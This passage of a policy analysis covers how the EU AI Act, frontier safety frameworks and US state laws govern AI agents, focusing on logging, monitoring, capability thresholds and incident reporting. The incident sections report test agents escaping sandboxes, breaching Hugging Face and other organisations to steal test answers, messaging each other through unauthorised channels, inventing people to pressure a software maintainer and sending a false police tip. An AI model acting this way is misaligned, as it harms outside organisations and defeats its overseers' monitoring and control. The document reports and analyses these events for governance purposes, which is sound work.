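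For most systems, however, Article 12 does not list what the log must contain. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents items such as the period of each use and the reference database as general minimum requirements, but the Act requires them only for remote biometric identification. A useful log for an agent would record each action, the model version, the available tools, the vendor's instructions and the relevant contents of memory. Without the model version, the firm might see that its shortlists changed in March but not that the vendor changed the model in the same week.

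Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing interaction with other AI systems, so it could detect the hospital's faulty alarms. It could also detect the job board's redesign, even though no substantial modification has occurred. If monitoring uncovers serious harm, the provider may also have to report an incident.

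Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the monitoring duty for AI in certain regulated products. That date seems to have little practical effect so far, because the rule classifying those systems as high-risk does not apply until August 2028.

Monitoring also depends on information that the provider may not have. CERRE notes that a company with many customers may know little about how they use its system, and that the Act does not appear to require customers who modify a system to tell the original provider. The provider of a hiring agent might see the shortlist the agent produced, but not that the customer's best hire that year was a candidate the agent had rejected.

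Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the deployer's duties to monitor the system and keep its logs are too light, given that the deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for detecting drift. A firm that hires once a year could delete the last round's logs before it has anything to compare them with. The firm may keep them longer, but they contain applicants' personal data, so it needs a good reason under the GDPR.

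### The morning after the model changed

The new model might read CVs more accurately overall but rank people with career breaks lower. A careful vendor would test both models on the same past applications, notice the difference and postpone the switch. If the change was unplanned and affects compliance, the Act treats the updated agent as a new system that needs its own assessment before it goes live.

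The owner may not know that the agent has changed. The instructions for use must describe changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment, but the Act does not clearly require the provider to announce when it makes them. The firm could ask for notice in its contract, or at least for a visible version number. It could also save a set of old applications, rerun the agent on them after each change, and read the applications of anyone whose position moved sharply.

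The firm can test its invoice agent in a similar way, on old invoices whose correct payee and amount it already knows. But a small test will catch only large failures. If the new model makes mistakes on 5% of invoices instead of 1%, a test of 20 invoices would show no mistakes about 36% of the time. The firm would need to test 59 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A vendor with thousands of customers could spot the same deterioration within days, but Article 72 doesn't require the vendor to look for it, because this agent isn't classed as high-risk.

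The approval rule for payments still works on Wednesday. The saved list of accounts and the €1,000 limit are in the payment software, and the vendor replaced only the model.

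## Dangerous capabilities: lab safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Before the vendor installed the new model, the model's developer had probably tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Large AI developers run such tests under their frontier safety frameworks, which began as voluntary promises about models when most people used models to chat. These frameworks matter for agents because several dangers they cover, such as hacking, involve an AI system taking actions, and because the EU and some American states now require developers to have similar ones.

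### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one. The frameworks use different terms but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely without extra precautions.
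2. It evaluates new models to see how close they are to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, it adds safeguards. These include filters, monitoring and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Both cybersecurity levels describe what a model can do as an agent, since a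 model without tools can't attack anything by itself.

The results of these tests depend on the scaffolding. A model that fails to break into a test network with basic tools might succeed with better ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore calls for testing models with the kind of scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

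The company then has to interpret the results. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic has a similar weakness. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

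The third step is also less binding than it used to be. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

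That reasoning makes sense for one company, but every company could use it, and then none would stop. Anthropic's answer is that third parties should decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have succeeded.

### Hacking, AI research and loss of control

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published on the dangers most relevant to agents.

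| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical levels, as described above | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any team improving AI at a similar cost |
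| Loss of control | Systems with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Three tiers, which rise with autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |
| Models used inside the company | Risk reports cover those that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models | Critical safeguards apply during development; the governance framework covers internal use "in some cases" | High-risk internal uses need approval once a model reaches a research or stealth threshold |

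None of the companies treats autonomy as a severe danger by itself. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that prompted more tests, and it is not among the current thresholds. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control combine autonomy with deception, which seems right, because an agent that works alone for a week may be doing something harmless, such as reconciling accounts. At the second tier, a model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when somebody monitors the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those on AI that improves itself.

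Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because hacking is one of the clearest dangers of a capable agent. But California requires large developers, including Anthropic, to manage the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so a reader who consults only its best-known policy will miss part of what the company has to do.

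The thresholds for AI research are hard to measure, and Anthropic has revised its own several times. Under version 3.4 of its framework, a model that speeds up research enormously does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant, perhaps because computing power has become scarcer. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, but agents would still be doing much of the research and would have many chances to interfere with it. The separate sabotage threshold would have to cover that risk.

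Models used inside the company deserve this attention because they may have wider access than any customer would allow. An agent that writes research code could affect the training of the company's next model or the tests used to decide whether that model is safe. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, but only against misalignment and the dangers of automated research. It considers background checks and access limits enough to stop its own staff from misusing a model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's 2025 decision to cover misaligned models used internally but called the safeguards underspecified and inadequate.

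### OpenAI since August 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, a few weeks after its agents breached Hugging Face, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first measures. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. The framework worked as intended in this respect, because OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the threshold.

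Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced broader changes. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

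The company had a detailed framework, but it had previously focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. A framework that focuses on what a model can do before release may put too little emphasis on what the model can reach during training.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could do a lot in that hour, so its environment has to be isolated well enough to contain it in the meantime.

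OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. By the end of the month, Astra was running Dots, which consumers can use. The framework allows this because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not prohibit release.

OpenAI is also changing the framework itself, and said in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to make these practices official. In November, its *Managing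 frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Safeguards at each stage suit agents better than a single decision before release, since an agent with tools can do damage during training.

It is less clear who will apply the new rules. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

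### Harms left to product policy

These frameworks would not have stopped the firm's agent from sending €40,000 to the wrong supplier. OpenAI's governance framework deals with severe harm, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A single incident would have to involve more than 20,000 payments of €40,000 to reach $1 billion. This is conceivable if one malicious invoice fooled thousands of agents running on the same model. An agent that ignores a toner supplier's ban on automated access is even further from these thresholds than the firm's payment.

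Capability thresholds also don't suit many ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two suppliers. They are meant for dangers that grow as models improve, but a better model should make these mistakes less often, so no level of capability would trigger safeguards against them.

Developers leave these harms out deliberately. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices, which cover risks outside the framework. The division is reasonable, because a team that had to consider both misdirected invoices and engineered viruses would probably do worse at both. But it leaves the firm dependent on product policy, such as a vendor's rules for customers or Operator's request for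 approval before it submitted an order. A company can change such policies quickly, and Anthropic's promise to publish regular risk reports does not cover them.

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined how much developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, including chat products, browser agents and business software. It relies on public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They judged 13 of the agents to have the highest levels of autonomy. Only four of these, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

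A developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything, so these counts measure disclosure, not safety. They also predate the personal agents of autumn 2026. But they suggest that companies with frontier frameworks disclose more about their agents than most vendors do, including vendors that build on those companies' models. The small firm would have had little published evidence for comparing most of these products.

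### When a framework becomes a legal duty

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track and report serious incidents
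- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for employees of AI companies, these duties apply to frontier companies that have used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice turns Article 55 of the AI Act into something like a frontier safety framework. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must assess and manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kodama and Chen say enforcement starts in August 2026. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

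Several parts of this chapter concern agents. Among the capabilities that could create systemic risk, it lists autonomy, long-term planning and the use of tools, including "computer use". It separately lists the tools a model can access and the level of human oversight, so signatories have to consider a model's setting as well as its abilities. Their tests should match the scaffolding and tools they expect people to use with the model. The suggested safeguards include ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them, which are close to what NIST has been working on.

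The chapter also sets stricter testing standards than a developer might choose. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and signatories should generally use independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

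SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
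- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item describes a dangerous agent more directly than almost anything in the AI Act. It also avoids the problem that software can't form criminal intent, because it covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. But the word "meaningful" could cause disputes. Suppose an agent drains thousands of bank accounts while an employee approves every transfer without reading the requests. The developer could argue that a person was overseeing the agent. California could reply that the oversight wasn't meaningful, and the experiments on approval fatigue would support that argument.

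*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The drawback is that each company writes the promises that will bind it, and the threat of fines may encourage vague promises, which are harder to break. It may also encourage companies to keep their legal documents separate from more ambitious policies. OpenAI's governance framework is its official framework under SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law. A company that departs from its more ambitious policy does not necessarily violate its legal framework.

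The law requires large developers to send California summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. It also prohibits companies from retaliating against employees in California who work on risk if they report a serious danger or a violation. That protection could be valuable because an outsider would be unlikely to discover that an agent in a research cluster had too much access.

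New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a similar framework in SB 315, and Singer and colleagues say California's law inspired it.

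### Does regulating the model regulate the agent?

These laws place their main duties on the company that trains the model. The case for this is largely practical. A few companies make the models behind most powerful agents, and they have the money and expertise to test for dangers such as advanced hacking. A ten-person vendor could not repeat those tests every time it added a tool to its agent. If the developer trains a model to refuse to write malicious software, or monitors requests for it, every agent that uses the model through the developer's servers gets some protection.

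This protection has limits even for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards, so its framework includes security levels against theft. The same problem arises when a company publishes the weights. Compute thresholds also leave out smaller models, which can just as easily send money to the wrong account.

The deeper objection is that an agent's risk depends on its tools, access and setting, which the model's developer can't fully foresee. Testing the model alone would not show whether a customer had let the agent change the company's payroll or only answer questions about it.

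The developers' own documents support this objection. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one organisation and not in another. Google DeepMind expects faster AI research to come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing these duties, but hosts, deployers and users each control something that the developer doesn't.

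SB 53 deals with the question only briefly. It excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion works when the other software is plainly at fault. It is less helpful when the harm required both a capable model and a vendor that gave the model administrator access, because the model contributed but its developer may not have known about the access.

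How far model regulation covers agents therefore depends on the harm. Regulating the model is the best available approach to an agent that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, because such an agent can do damage with only common tools and one careless or malicious user. Prompt injection requires action from both the developer, who can train the model to resist attacks, and the vendor, who can limit the damage when one succeeds. For mistaken payments, the limits in the payment software matter far more than the developer's framework. A much weaker model with permission to pay the firm's invoices is more dangerous to the firm's bank balance than a model rated Critical that can only read them.

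## What must be reported when an agent acts outside its task

Governments can judge safeguards only if they learn when they fail. In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies and one government institute entered or attacked real organisations' systems. Most public information about these events comes from organisations that chose to publish it. California and the EU already required incident reports by law, but whether those laws applied to the best-known case depended on a few phrases that no court had interpreted.

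### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped this environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

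Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In the worst case, it extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 9 September, Anthropic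 reported a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside company that had also built Anthropic's tests. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's containment and monitoring.

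The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

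In October, Anthropic described some milder cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says had minimal impact. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts two of them. A model that should have filled in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

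In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's breaches as one kind of event. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He says the breaches shared a lack of monitoring. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faults in the test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. That explanation fits Anthropic and Meta better than OpenAI, which had tested its environment beforehand.

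### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

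1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

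The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit the first or third kind because it injured nobody, although most people would call it a loss of control. Under this definition, an agent could move through a bank's computers for a month without creating a duty to report, provided nobody got hurt. The second kind requires harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, and the damage to Hugging Face was far smaller.

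The fourth kind is harder to rule out because it doesn't require injury. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find it unclear whether this kind applies.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, start with deception. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available, and at the time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August account slightly strengthens the case for deception because it describes agents communicating through unauthorised channels, though those channels were not necessarily secret.

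Readers of the law disagree most about its evaluation exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI had nothing to report because the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation it was running. But the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably falls outside the exception, and their reading is closer to the statute's words.

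KQED also mentions a case that fits the exception better. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. It then went beyond the challenge by building a route to the wider internet, and the exception might not cover that step.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and a breach with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. A regulator could reply that OpenAI itself later called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. Under SB 53, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight can also create a catastrophic risk. This makes the argument for a duty to report stronger than it was in July, but a lawyer could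 still advise OpenAI in good faith that it had no such duty.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to decide whether its model deceived it before anyone has investigated, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. Anthropic's experience supports them. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A 15-day limit would have expired on 8 August, between those two accounts.

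The fourth kind also doesn't cover the year's clearest deception, in which the agent in AISI's test lied to a software maintainer. The statute covers deception "against the frontier developer", which was Anthropic. AISI had no duty under SB 53 because it isn't a frontier developer. The breaches in Anthropic's own tests probably don't qualify either, because the company found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

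If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 4 August and could have been very short. The law requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI voluntarily published far more.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the same doubts apply. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. The shorter deadline makes the problem with deception worse, because the developer has less time to find out what its model did.

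### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

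The definition depends on harm, regardless of whether deception was involved or why the system failed. One death is enough, as it is in California when a developer loses control of a model. Serious harm to property also counts, even if the damage is a billion dollars or less.

Two articles turn it into a duty to report. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, which normally have 15 days to tell a national authority, 10 days after a death and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It has little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice puts numbers on that phrase:

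| Incident | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Signatories must also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

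On 20 July, OpenAI, which has signed the code, linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. If the five-day limit applied, a first report was due by 25 July. Two questions make this deadline uncertain.

One question is which of the models involved the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover. The preamble suggests that they do not normally cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The AI Office has a better argument for applying them to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach and was not just an internal prototype.

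The other question is whether a cyber breach is a serious incident by itself. The code lists such breaches separately, which suggests that it is. But the code also uses the Act's definitions, and the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. A developer could argue that the breach must also lead to one of the listed harms, such as the exposure of personal data in violation of the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right. The first reading fits the code better, because the five-day deadline would apply to far fewer breaches under the second, but a court would start with the Act.

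Anthropic's worst case may fit better than OpenAI's, even on the narrow reading. According to its September account, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If those users were in the EU, the third item in Article 3(49) could apply. AISI's test would probably not qualify, because the worst attempts failed and the code mentions near misses only as supporting data for a report on an actual incident.

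Even a clear violation in July would have carried little immediate risk for the companies. Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026.

The GDPR, an older law, requires an organisation in control of personal data to notify its regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty falls on the breached organisation, and Anthropic says the first two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusion. They could report it only after Anthropic told them. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 expressly requires a developer to tell the organisations its agent has entered.

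### When the clock starts

Most of these deadlines start when the incident is discovered, so an organisation that rarely checks its agents' records has longer to report than one that checks every day. Hoefer observes that the Philadelphia case involves several time periods. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time.

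| Event | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 19 to 20 July | By 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before publishing its report |
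| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

These organisations mostly acted within days of discovering what had happened. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert and, according to Pinsent Masons, briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities later the same day. The long delays came before discovery, so a duty to monitor agents during tests would address them, but a shorter reporting deadline would not.

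It can also be hard to decide when a company has discovered an incident. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. If discovery happens when any employee sees an incident, OpenAI's reporting period for the earlier escapes began six weeks before the breach. If someone must also understand the incident, poor internal communication gives the company more time to report.

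### What officials did next

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its later policy paper cites the breach as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. A company that has already published its failures has an interest in making competitors do the same. Arnold and Llerena argue that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose most face the most scrutiny.

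Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September. Such an order can direct state agencies, but only new legislation can change the statute's definition. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK's ICO made enquiries. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models without waiting for them to decide that they have had a serious incident.

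The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by requiring companies to disclose such incidents, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The requirement sounds less settled in Hoefer's account. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. The rule still lacks a form, a definition and a stated penalty, so a company would find it hard to comply with it precisely.

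Arnold and Llerena would prefer a broader legal duty to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show that a safeguard failed. In exchange, most reports could be brief or periodic, and only the worst cases would require urgent notice. They would also give an agency power to adjust the categories and investigate. Thallam agrees that Congress could plausibly require incident reports.

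A broad duty could produce more reports than officials can read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but found no case as severe as the four it already knew about. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise reports, which would help with minor cases.

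Companies may also write less candidly if they expect others to use their reports against them. Hoefer notes that a report on what engineers knew, and when, could help prevent the next incident but would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Confidentiality would reduce this problem, but it would also hide details that outside experts could use. After the Hugging Face breach, some of the most useful questions came from people outside government.

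### Control incidents

In mid-October, the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (which handles civilian cybersecurity) published a definition of a control incident. In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it doesn't require a victim. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

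This definition covers the Hugging Face breach whether or not it involved deception or catastrophic risk. It would also have covered the first escapes at OpenAI in May, when no one outside the company had been harmed. If OpenAI had treated those as incidents, investigated them and tightened its controls, it might have prevented the breach in July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

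The word "implicit" matters for AISI's test. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and did not tell them to leave real people alone, so they broke no written rule on that point. Few people would say this permitted them to deceive a software maintainer. Without "implicit", an operator could avoid having a control incident by writing vague instructions.

The term "uninstructed" is harder to apply, because Anthropic had told Claude to carry out an attack. In one case, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. That was probably still a control incident, because the task did not include real companies and the agencies' examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error.

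Actions that an adversary directs, for example through prompt injection, don't count as uninstructed. This exclusion is sensible because ordinary cybersecurity definitions already cover attacks on an agent, but it is less clear how it applies when several agents are involved. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents hesitated and then continued after another agent told them to go ahead. If the agent that told them to continue was an "adversarial source", their actions were instructed and fall outside the definition. The episode as a whole still qualifies because nobody had instructed the agent that gave the order, but an investigator would have to trace the instruction to its origin to know that.

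The practices go well beyond reporting. The agencies ask developers to limit agents' access, monitor them, preserve evidence and strengthen containment before restarting, then to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson notes that the agencies also warn against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. By contrast, the president of METR told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests.

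All of this is voluntary, and the agencies have left a method for scoring severity to future work. Until they produce one, each company will decide for itself what counts as "significant". The 20 visa applications show how hard that decision can be. The State Department processed none of them, but an agent had submitted official forms to a government, and Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident.

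| Event | "Critical safety incident" in the state laws | "Serious incident" in the AI Act | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Unclear | Arguable | Yes |
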